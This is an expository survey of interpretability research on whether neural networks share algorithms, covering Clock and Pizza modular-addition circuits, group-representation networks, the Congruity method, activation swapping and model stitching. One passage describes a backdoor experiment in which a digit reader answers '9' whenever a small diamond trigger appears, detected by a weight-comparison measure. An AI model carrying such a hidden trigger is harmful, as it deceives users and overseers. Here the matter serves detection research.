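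The doubled companion frequencies make the network's scores harder to classify. The scores of supposed Pizza networks can be closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula. Yip and colleagues argue that this happens because the doubled frequencies raise the scores exactly where the Pizza's scores are weak.

### Measures that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares the gradients of a score with respect to the two input embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity of these gradients, so 100% means that they always point in the same direction. The Pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, so the gradients are the same. The Clock algorithm multiplies each coordinate by a coordinate of the other input, so the gradients generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was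 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b. The experimenter groups the input pairs by their difference, averages the score's variation within each group, and divides by the variation over all pairs. If the score depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza formula, the result is 0. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. Zhong and colleagues treat values below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

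They also compared the scores directly with the two formulas. After they isolated one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula can explain this much even if the network doesn't use the Clock algorithm, because the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. A short calculation shows that the Clock formula would explain about 81% of the variance in the scores of a network that followed the Pizza formula exactly.

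To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention the network could learn. At an attention rate of 0, every position receives the same fixed weight, and at 1 the transformer works normally. Networks learned the Pizza at low rates and the Clock at high rates, with a sharp change in between. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks, probably because they can do more with their linear layers. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

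Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that formed clean circles. The rest had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza therefore concerns a minority of the networks in this experiment.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out a more general procedure. They compare this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

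Since 12 is 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can add modulo 12 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. For 5 + 9, the remainders after division by 3 are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The remainders after division by 4 are 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The numbers from 0 to 11 that leave 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so 5 + 9 is 2 modulo 12. These evenly spaced sets are called cosets.

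This does not work for 59 because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are neighbours on a circle of some frequency. At frequency 1, the neighbours of 2 on the 12-hour clock are 1 and 3. At frequency 5, each hour is 150° from the previous one, so the numbers appear around the circle in the order 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7, and the neighbours of 2 are 9 and 7. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {9, 2, 7} have only 2 in common.

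A network adds up scores across frequencies, which has an effect similar to intersecting sets. With frequency 1 alone, the Clock formula gives the answer 2 a score of 1 and the next-highest answers 0.87. With frequencies 1 and 5 together, the answer 2 gets a score of 2 and the next-highest answers, 0 and 4, get 1, so the lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

McCracken and colleagues prove how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every rival by more than δ*m*, provided that

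m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For *n* = 59, a probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, this gives five frequencies, and for a number a hundred times as large it gives nine. The Chinese remainder theorem also needs few parts, because a number *n* has at most about log *n* factors. When the researchers trained networks on a wide range of *n*, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of *n*, as predicted. The exception was networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used nearly every available frequency for reasons the researchers don't know.

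Their evidence comes from fully connected networks and transformers with one to four hidden layers, including transformers with Zhong's two attention settings. Nearly every neuron in the first layer was close to what they call a simple neuron, whose value before the ReLU is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. In the fully connected networks, they replaced every neuron in every layer with a formula built from such waves and kept 100% accuracy. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. When *n* was 66, which is not prime, all the designs favoured the frequencies that give exact cosets.

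This is good evidence that the networks share a structure, but the procedure that unifies them is loose. McCracken and colleagues call it a template and compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza remain different ways of filling in the template. The definition of an approximate coset also puts no useful limit on its size, so any neuron that follows a single wave will be active on one. The theorem about frequencies uses the Clock's formula for the scores, without the Pizza's factor that depends on a − b.

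*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama uses another method for modular addition questions, such as what time it is four hours after 18:00. It adds in base 10, as it would for ordinary numbers. Groups of neurons compute 18 + 4 = 22 in separate planes, each of which represents the sum modulo 2, 5, 10 or 20. One neuron behaves the same way for seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. Llama's method resembles the remainder method, except that its periods come from decimal notation instead of the 24 hours or 12 months in the question. For the months, the model still has to convert 13 to January.

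### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They examine the shape that the values of all the first-layer neurons of one frequency form together over all the input pairs.

Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles of the inputs on the circle of that frequency. Before the ReLU, a simple neuron has the value

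cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where the phases φ_L and φ_R are fixed angles that the neuron acquires in training. If both phases equal φ, the value can be rewritten as

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the group, and only the weights cos φ and −sin φ differ. The neurons' values therefore contain only two numbers' worth of information, however many neurons there are. For inputs 5 and 9, the two numbers are −0.87 and −0.5, the coordinates of the Pizza algorithm's midpoint multiplied by two. Over all input pairs, these points fill a disc.

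If the phases differ, the neurons carry four numbers, the two coordinates of each input. For 5 and 9 these are −0.87, 0.5, 0 and −1. Each input can move around its circle independently of the other, so the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two pairs of coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

The theorem assumes that the group has at least two simple neurons and that the phases for the two inputs follow the same distribution over a continuous range of angles. Then, with probability 1, the values form the disc if each neuron has equal phases for the two inputs, and need all four coordinates otherwise. The Clock's point, at the angle θ_a + θ_b on the circle, cannot occur in either case because it requires products of coordinates.

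Real phases are never exactly equal, so it matters how close they are. If a neuron's phases differ by 11.5°, which is less than two steps on a circle of 59 numbers, about 1% of the variance falls outside the disc's two dimensions. If the phases are independent, each of the four dimensions has a quarter of the variance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the group examined, and the points formed a disc. The supposed Clock network therefore had the Pizza's shape, as did a simple network that adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a hidden layer. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, the points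 formed a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four directions.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on many newly trained networks of these four designs. The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, but the appendix gives it as the number of each design. For every neuron, they found the input pair that activated it most. This pair has a = b when the neuron's phases for the two inputs are equal. In the networks that add the embeddings, the pairs fell on the line a = b. In the transformers with fixed or learned attention, most were on or near that line. In the networks that place the embeddings side by side, they were spread widely.

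Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the resulting distributions using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the networks with side-by-side embeddings. In a separate test, they trained networks with one to three layers, 100 times for each design, and counted the holes in each shape. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. The first layers of both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs, and later layers moved towards the circle of answers.

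The networks with side-by-side embeddings also cast doubt on the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used. These networks have no attention, so by Zhong and colleagues' account they should not be able to use the Clock. Yet they had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the combination that was supposed to identify the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures only detect whether a neuron's two phases differ.

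### Differences that remain

Transformers with learned attention and transformers with fixed attention are similar but not identical. All the differences between their distributions were statistically significant. Gradient symmetricity separated the two kinds fairly well, with a value of 0.78 on the same statistic, and distance irrelevance separated them less well, at 0.21. But the transformers with learned attention varied widely on both measures, and some were indistinguishable from those with fixed attention.

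The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in the transformers with learned attention contain a wave that depends on a + b, in addition to the two waves of a simple neuron. The Clock needs this kind of term. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard it as a side effect of attention acting as a weak extra non-linear layer. Since two directions explain more than 99% of the variance, any such term must be small in the group they examined.

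However, a small term may still matter, because the outputs can depend heavily on a direction that accounts for little of the variance in the activations. An interchange intervention could test this by replacing only the part of the activations outside the disc with its value on another input. The result of the earlier test with isolated circles also needs an explanation. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, one network failed at particular differences between the inputs and the other did not. If both networks use the disc in the same way, they must differ somewhere after the first layer.

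Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that all four designs approximate one map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, but pass through different shapes on the way. Like the approximate remainder theorem, this is a claim about a shared template, so the intermediate states can still differ. For example, a disc loses information that a torus keeps. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (4, 10) and (1, 7) share a point on the disc but have different points on the torus.

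### Same answers, different scores

Whether these networks do the same computation depends on what counts as the same, and one formalism from AI safety research makes that choice explicit. It describes a computing system by the inputs or programs it accepts, a rule that assigns each of them a behaviour, the system's resources, and the part of the behaviour an observer can see. To compare two systems, the researcher must first choose a space of possible behaviours. The systems have a similarity of 1 if they produce exactly the same behaviours in that space, and 0 if they have none in common.

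The Clock and the Pizza have a similarity of 1 if behaviour is defined as a complete table of answers, because both answer every pair correctly. The similarity falls to 0 when behaviour is defined as a complete table of scores, because the Pizza's scores contain a factor that depends on a − b. An observer who sees only the top-scoring answer therefore can't tell the networks apart, while one who can read the scores or gradients can.

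We can extend the comparison to other properties.

| What the observer compares | Zhong's two example networks |
|---|---|
| Answers to all pairs | Same |
| Exact scores | Different |
| Shape of first-layer values in one frequency group | Both a disc |
| Effect of small changes to each embedding | Different |
| Accuracy with only one circle left | Different |

The scores can matter even to someone who cares only about the answers. For nearly opposite inputs, a Pizza circle scores the right answer only slightly higher than the wrong ones, so noise or rounding could change the result. The network's other circles reduce this risk.

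But comparing exact scores is too strict a test to settle the dispute. Two Clock networks with different frequencies have different scores, so their similarity is 0, the same as for a Clock and a Pizza. A state map between the networks' intermediate quantities would be more informative, since it could show that a change of frequency only relabels the circle. For example, multiplying every number by 5 modulo 12 turns the frequency-5 circle into the frequency-1 circle.

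Networks can also differ when researchers agree on the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, the procedures that turn errors into changes in the weights. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same computation with waves, and their checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. Yet the number of neurons taking part varied greatly. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer behaved as though about 154 of its 256 neurons were in use. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, this rose to about 254, with a similar fit to the training data and slightly lower test accuracy.

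The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated ones could be made smaller and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle.

### The same dispute over permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of combining rule a group, and the hours of a clock under addition are another example. Researchers who trained networks to combine permutations also disagreed about what the networks had learned, this time about networks trained with identical set-ups.

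Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use representations, which write each element of a group as a matrix so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. The network looks up the matrices of the two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate by comparing its matrix with the product. The score is a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and is highest for the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), and the method becomes the Clock. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and discarding the rest reduced the network's error.

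Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the neurons track cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move one particular item to one particular place. A neuron can do this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of the five places the first rearrangement puts the item in. The second depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to the target place, and takes the same values with opposite signs. The sum is 0 exactly when the two places match, which means the combined rearrangement takes the item to the target. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of item and target place, identify the combined rearrangement.

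In 128 networks for five items and 100 for six, over 99.2% of the neurons were at least partly organised around cosets. Stander and colleagues also tested their coset account by changing the networks. A ReLU neuron can't respond to a negative sum, so the account predicts that absolute values would work better. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell by several orders of magnitude.

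Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The network learns a small set of vectors that each matrix of a representation permutes. A neuron built from such vectors belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had seen. The structure also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size, since the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

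To test an explanation of a network, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and worked out how far its scores could be from the real network's. On any input where the idealised network's lead for the right answer is larger than that distance, the real network must also be right. If the explanation is good, this takes less time than trying every input.

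For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair of inputs. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them, although this may partly reflect how the researchers turned it into a proof. The new explanation also failed for about half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half. They repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not fit the coset explanation, and the results went in the same direction, so a successful intervention was weak evidence for that explanation.

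A proof now supports part of the combined picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any finite group, each neuron in a network with one hidden layer almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller ones, or on that representation and its mirror image. Each neuron also keeps only the simplest possible part of the representation's matrix, which matches the form that Wu and colleagues found. The proof covers networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU and that are trained on every pair. It doesn't establish that the vectors form a small set that the matrices swap around, the property that produces cosets.

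Even if all these networks use representations, they don't all use the same ones. Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations and the order in which they appeared varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. They called this weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but not particular circuits. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it.

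## Testing whether two models share an algorithm nobody has written down

In the disputes over modular addition and permutations, researchers proposed an algorithm for each network and then compared the proposals. Nobody can write down an algorithm for predicting the next word of an arbitrary text, so this approach fails for most of what a language model does. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare two networks without interpreting either. If their method works, researchers could learn that a large model shares its algorithm with a small one, and then study only the small one.

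### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. For example, any implementation of Program B's running count also implements Program A's running parity, but the reverse is not true, so the two algorithms are not equivalent. The algorithms of Programs A and C are equivalent because the map between their states works in both directions.

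To apply the principle, a researcher needs many implementations of the unknown algorithm. Sun and Toneva get them by disturbing the network. If a component plays no part in a task, changing it produces a network with different activations but the same algorithm. Their method, Congruity, compares such variants of two networks, X and Y, over many rounds:

1. Make two variants of X and two variants of Y, run them on a set of inputs, and record their activations.
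2. Check whether one variant of X is closer to the other variant of X than to a variant of Y. If it is, add a point.
3. Check whether one variant of Y is closer to the other variant of Y than to a variant of X. If it is, add a point.
4. After the last round, divide the points by the number of rounds to get *s*, which lies between 0 and 2. The score is 1 − |s − 1|.

"Closer" refers to linear representation similarity, which finds the linear transformation that best turns one network's activations into the other's, does the same in the opposite direction, and takes the larger of the two errors as the distance. Rotating a network's activations therefore doesn't change the distance. The disc and the torus from modular addition would count as different, because a linear map can flatten the torus into the disc but can't recover the torus from the disc.

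If X and Y share an algorithm and their variants differ from one another to the same degree, each check succeeds about half the time, so *s* is about 1 and the score is about 1. If the algorithms produce clearly different activations, both checks nearly always succeed, so *s* is close to 2 and the score is close to 0. For example, if one check succeeds in 18 of 20 rounds and the other in 17, *s* is 35/20 = 1.75 and the score is 0.25.

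Adding the two checks' success rates can hide a difference between the models. Suppose X's variants all have nearly identical activations, while Y's variants are each 10 away from X's, in directions at right angles to one another. Two variants of Y are then about 14 apart. The check on X always succeeds and the check on Y always fails, so *s* is 1 and the score is perfect, although X's variants look nothing like Y's. Reporting the two success rates separately would reveal the problem, since both should be near one half.

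### Six ways to recognize a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on a task for which they could write the algorithms themselves. A network receives ten numbers from 1 to 10 and must decide whether each number appears exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list and then check it in different ways. The other two look for duplicates, since a list of ten with no duplicates must include every number from 1 to 10.

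| Algorithm | On 3, 1, 2 (a permutation) | On 1, 2, 2 (not one) |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then check that all steps between neighbours are equal | steps 1, 1 | steps 1, 0 |
| Sort downwards, add 0, 1, 2 and check that the results are equal | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Sort, then check that odd and even numbers alternate | odd, even, odd | odd, even, even |
| Replace each number with how many are smaller, then look for duplicates | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

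They translated each algorithm into the weights of a transformer and trained 100 new networks to imitate each transformer. The new networks had two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 activations per position. They had to give the right answers and also respond to interchange interventions as the original transformer did. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Networks with the same algorithm had high Congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one that looks for duplicates. An intermediate score is reasonable for the sorting algorithms because they differ only in the final check.

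The result is good evidence that linear similarity can separate algorithms across networks of very different sizes. It is weaker evidence for the whole method, which is meant for unknown algorithms, because Sun and Toneva trained these variants to match a known one. The training may also have led networks with the same algorithm to store its variables in similar ways, making them easier to match than networks that learned it independently.

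### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then compared language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters on the task of naming which of two people receives something. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one.

The researchers made ten variants of each model by changing its attention heads. They ran the model on a sentence with two names, but replaced the outputs of the heads outside the known circuit with the outputs those heads give when the names are swapped. They then compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families of variants, and 0.13 between them.

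Two pairs did not fit this pattern. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters resembled the medium GPT-2, and the one with 410 million resembled the small GPT-2. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest the heads that copy the name to the output may be similar.

They conclude that the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters share an algorithm for this task, so interpreting the smaller one is enough. That agrees with the earlier circuit studies. But the models in each family also share training data and general design, which alone could make their activations similar. An experiment to separate the two explanations would need one family whose models use different algorithms, or two families that use the same algorithm.

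Making the variants also required knowing which heads belonged to the circuit, information that came from the kind of study the method is supposed to replace. Sun and Toneva reply that researchers need only a list of unimportant components, which is much easier to find than a minimal circuit because it can be made by disturbing components and measuring the effect. But components that are unimportant one at a time may matter together. If two heads hold copies of the same value, disturbing only one leaves the answer unchanged, but disturbing both may ruin it. A network can also have several circuits for one task, each leaving out different components, so two researchers could make different variants of the same model and get different scores.

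### Predicting words and naming parts of speech

Sun and Toneva also used Congruity to compare two tasks within GPT-2. The first is ordinary next-word prediction on 100 sentences from the web. The second is naming parts of speech from examples, so after "tree:noun" and "run:verb", the model should complete "fluffy:" with "adjective". They expected the two tasks to be most alike where the next word depends mainly on grammar.

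The score over all words and punctuation marks was 0.48, and the scores for predicting articles and prepositions were not significantly different. Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, both groups with a medium effect size. Punctuation in general and opening brackets scored only slightly above the average. Sun and Toneva suggest that a comma or an opening bracket depends more on meaning, whereas the end of a sentence or bracketed phrase depends on structure.

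The pattern fits the researchers' expectation, but they chose the groups by judgement, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. The baseline is also hard to interpret because it is higher than the average of 0.43 for two sorting algorithms that solve the same problem, even though predicting words and naming parts of speech are different problems. The scores depend on how the researchers made the variants, and their method differed in each experiment, so a score of 0.48 may not mean the same thing in each.

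### Why the level of detail has to be fixed

Sun and Toneva use the word "interpretation" for an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. They prove that if any level of detail is allowed, two models count as equivalent whenever they give the same outputs. Their proof gives three ways to make the models match.

One way is to describe each model as a single step from input to output, which removes the difference between Programs A and D.

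A larger model can run both models side by side and average their outputs. Since the outputs are equal, the average matches them. If the two models use algorithms A and D, the larger model implements both, so a shared implementation does not show that two algorithms are the same.

The last way uses a spare variable, one that has no effect on the output. In mathematics, a single real number can hold as much information as a long list of them. For example, taking digits in turn from 0.5283 and 0.9146 gives 0.59218436, from which both numbers can be recovered. If each model has a spare variable, a reversible map can pair the two models' outputs and store the rest of each model's state in the other's spare variable. The models then count as relabelled versions of each other. Real networks have limited precision, but the alignment maps that match any network to any algorithm use the same trick,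 so the maps must be limited in some way.

In Congruity, the level of detail depends entirely on which disturbances the researcher treats as harmless. For example, Program B stores a count, and adding 2 to it never changes the answer. A researcher who allows this disturbance treats B as storing only the parity, while one who forbids it treats the exact count as part of the algorithm. Researchers can use the method without writing the algorithm down, but they still have to decide which differences matter.

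### What the theorems prove

For their theorems, Sun and Toneva treat each algorithm as a set of implementations. To measure the distance between two sets, they find the distance from each implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other, then take the largest of these distances. They also define the width of a set, which they call interpretive compression, as the greatest distance between two of its members.

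Under the first theorem, the distance between the algorithms is at most the sum of the two widths, plus the distance between the two models' activations, plus some error terms. Similar activations therefore guarantee similar algorithms only when both sets are narrow. In the permutation experiment, Sun and Toneva chose networks with many unused parts, which makes the sets wide and the guarantee weak.

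The second theorem is a lower limit, meant to show that very different activations imply different algorithms. If *d* is the distance between the activations, the distance between the algorithms is at least

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1).

Here δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each model's activations are from being a linear transformation of its output, and how far its output is from being a linear transformation of its activations. Δ is the greatest difference between the two models' outputs, and λ measures how much changing the implementation can change the activations.

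The limit is never above zero, because another result in the same paper shows that *d* is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. We can turn the first model's activations into its output with an error of δ₁, replace that output with the second model's with an error of Δ, and turn the result into the second model's activations with an error of δ₂. The theorem therefore implies only that the distance is not negative, which is true of any distance. The same calculation shows a problem with the approach, because if the error terms are small, any two models with similar outputs must have similar activations, whatever algorithms they use.

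The third theorem, about the checks in Congruity, is meant to show that a model will usually be closer to its own variant than to the other model, unless the variants of one algorithm are widely scattered or variants of different algorithms are close. The argument works if the distance between the algorithms exceeds the spread of each algorithm's variants by some margin. The stated theorem omits this condition and, taken literally, implies that the check always succeeds, which is false because the check succeeds only half the time when the two algorithms are the same. Confidence in Congruity therefore has to rest mainly on the experiments.

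### Similar activations and similar functions

Two networks can compute the same function with different activations, or different functions with the same activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves this for two-layer linear networks and uses simulations for non-linear ones. For example, in a network with one hidden number, multiplying the input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as multiplying it by 1 and then by 6, but the hidden numbers differ. Multiplying by 2 and then by −3 gives the same hidden number as the first network but flips the sign of the output.

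Braun and colleagues also find that networks have much less freedom if they must tolerate noise in their weights. In the small example, independent errors in the two weights add variance to the output in proportion to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 37 for weights of 1 and 6, and 13 for weights of 2 and 3. It is smallest when both weights are about 2.45, or both are about −2.45, which fixes the hidden number except for its sign. Two networks may therefore have similar activations partly because training made both robust.

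Linear similarity can also miss a shared algorithm. If one network stores numbers along a line and another stores them around a circle, no linear map turns the line into the circle, even if the networks go through the same steps. Sun and Toneva note that their theory allows more flexible comparisons, but added flexibility brings a comparison closer to the unrestricted maps that match everything.

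A comparison of activations also depends on the inputs that the researcher tries. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing weights. The method requires networks that multiply linear functions of the input together instead of applying an activation function such as ReLU. Each network is then a polynomial, and two such networks have a similarity score of exactly 1 when their functions are the same up to a positive factor. The score doesn't depend on how each network divides the computation among its neurons.

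They tested the method on a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. The researchers trained a network to read house numbers, and then to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Measures that used only ordinary images missed the change, but the new measure detected it and traced it to the output for 9. However, the new measure compares the functions that networks compute. If A and D were networks of this kind with the same polynomial, it would give them a score of 1 even though their algorithms differ.

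### Swapping activations between two networks

None of these comparisons tests whether a network uses the activations that look similar. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) tests this by moving activations from one network into another and observing how the second behaves.

In the main task, a network reads up to 20 items, then a signal, and must output one response symbol per item. For each of two trained networks, the method learns a rotation of the activations that collects the behaviourally relevant activity in a few coordinates. The experimenter copies the values of those coordinates from one network into the other while the two are processing different inputs. If the first network has counted five items and the second has counted two, the second should continue as if it had counted five. Nobody has to propose an algorithm, because the expected answer comes from the first network's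 behaviour.

The swaps go in both directions between the networks, and also within each network from one input to another. The swaps within a network tend to make the rotation keep irrelevant activity out of the shared coordinates. Grant reports the IIA for the worst-performing direction.

Programs A and B show why swaps should be tested in both directions. Copying A's parity into B's counter works, because counts of 0 and 1 lead to the same answers as counts of 2 and 3, respectively. Copying B's count into A fails with a linear map, because no linear map can turn the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 into the parities 0, 1, 0 and 1. If B has counted 2, A receives a value it has no rule for. An experimenter who tried only the swap from A to B would wrongly conclude that the two programs store the same thing.

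Grant compared the swaps with two correlation measures. One of them, representational similarity analysis, measures how much each network's activations differ between every pair of inputs, then correlates those differences across the two networks. Two recurrent networks with different starting weights could exchange their stored activity successfully. When Grant paired a recurrent network with a two-layer transformer, the correlation measures suggested that their activations were similar, but IIA was low.

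The networks differ in how they use the count. The recurrent network stores it and updates it after each symbol, so changing the count affects everything that follows. The transformer recalculates the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so a count copied in at one position soon becomes irrelevant. The activations can therefore be similar at each step even though the networks carry information forward differently. Congruity also compares activations, so it could miss this difference unless the disturbances happened to expose it.

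The correlation measure also misleadingly showed little similarity between the embeddings of two recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights, even though the swaps worked. Much of the discrepancy came from the type of correlation used, because another standard type gave a value close to the maximum.

### Why replacing everything is too easy

Researchers can also use model stitching to test whether two networks are compatible. They train a map that turns the first network's activations into input for the later layers of the second, then check whether the combination still performs the task. In Grant's experiment, stitching was almost perfect even when the map could pass on only two dimensions, while Model Alignment Search needed about four.

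Stitching is easier than copying a few coordinates for two reasons. The stitching map can use activity that has no effect on the first network's own behaviour. It also replaces the second network's activations completely, so it needs only one workable set of activations for each answer, whereas copied coordinates have to work with whatever is already in the rest of the second network.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show how lenient stitching can be. They successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. The noise result is easier to explain if there is one cluster for each class of image, since a map can then send each cluster to activations that produce the corresponding answer. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes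 such results to ordinary stitching ignoring a model's invariances, the input changes that don't affect it.

Model Alignment Search can also test a single variable if the researcher specifies it. Grant trained recurrent networks to output the number of items exactly, rounded to a multiple of 3, or modulo 4. Grant could find a variable that behaved like a count in each network, but these variables did not transfer well between networks trained on different tasks. In another comparison, the count transferred well to a network doing arithmetic when it replaced the number of operations left to do, but less well when it replaced the running total, even when both covered the same small range of numbers. These networks probably represent a countdown and a sum in different ways.

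Grant also fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activity between two toxic models worked better than exchanging it between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but exchanges between two non-toxic models did not work significantly better than these mixed exchanges. The approach might help identify a misaligned model by comparing it with known examples, but all the models came from the same base model, and Grant offers the result as a proof of principle.

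### Activations that no input produces

Swapping can produce activations outside a network's normal range, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. This weakness also affects the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia. Suppose all of a network's normal activations lie in a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods of intervention, and all of them shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

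The shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and these may happen to produce the answer the researcher expected. The swap then appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works, when it has only revealed something the network can do in an abnormal state.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when a swapped activation differs from natural activations that represent the same values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift without making the swaps less accurate. The penalty discourages harmless shifts too, because it doesn't identify which shifts activate hidden pathways.

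## An agent that learns what its own internal states mean by acting

So far, a researcher outside the system could observe both its inputs and its internal states. But the parts inside a system lack this access. A nerve cell deep in the brain, for example, receives signals from other cells but not the light that caused them. To learn for itself what its internal states stand for, a system has to rely on those states alone or on how they change when it acts.

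Choe (2019), in *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, compares the agent's situation to sitting in a dark room with four light bulbs that blink now and then. Each bulb stands for something outside, but the person can't work out what by watching. This is a small version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. The problem is to explain how symbols can mean something to the system that contains them when only people outside interpret them. Choe's solution is to add a joystick that moves a camera outside, so the person can see how the bulbs respond to each movement.

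### Four detectors seen from inside

Choe and Bhamidipati (2004), in *Autonomous Acquisition of the Meaning of Sensory States Through Sensory-Invariance Driven Action*, simulated an agent that looks at an image through a window 9 pixels wide and 9 high. The agent has four internal detectors, one each for lines at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° to the horizontal. It can tell only which detector is active, not which angle that detector responds to.

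An experimenter who can see both the image *I* and the signal *S* can decode the signal with Bayes' theorem:

P(I | S) = P(S | I) × P(I) / P(S).

To estimate P(S | I), the chance of a signal given an image, the experimenter shows the agent many images and records its signals. The agent can't do this because it has access only to its signals, not to the images. There are 24 ways to pair four detectors with four directions. If all the directions are equally common and follow each other equally often, the stream of signals fits all 24 equally well. Choe (2011), in *Action-Based Autonomous Grounding*, concludes that a passive observer cannot solve the problem.

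### Moving along a line

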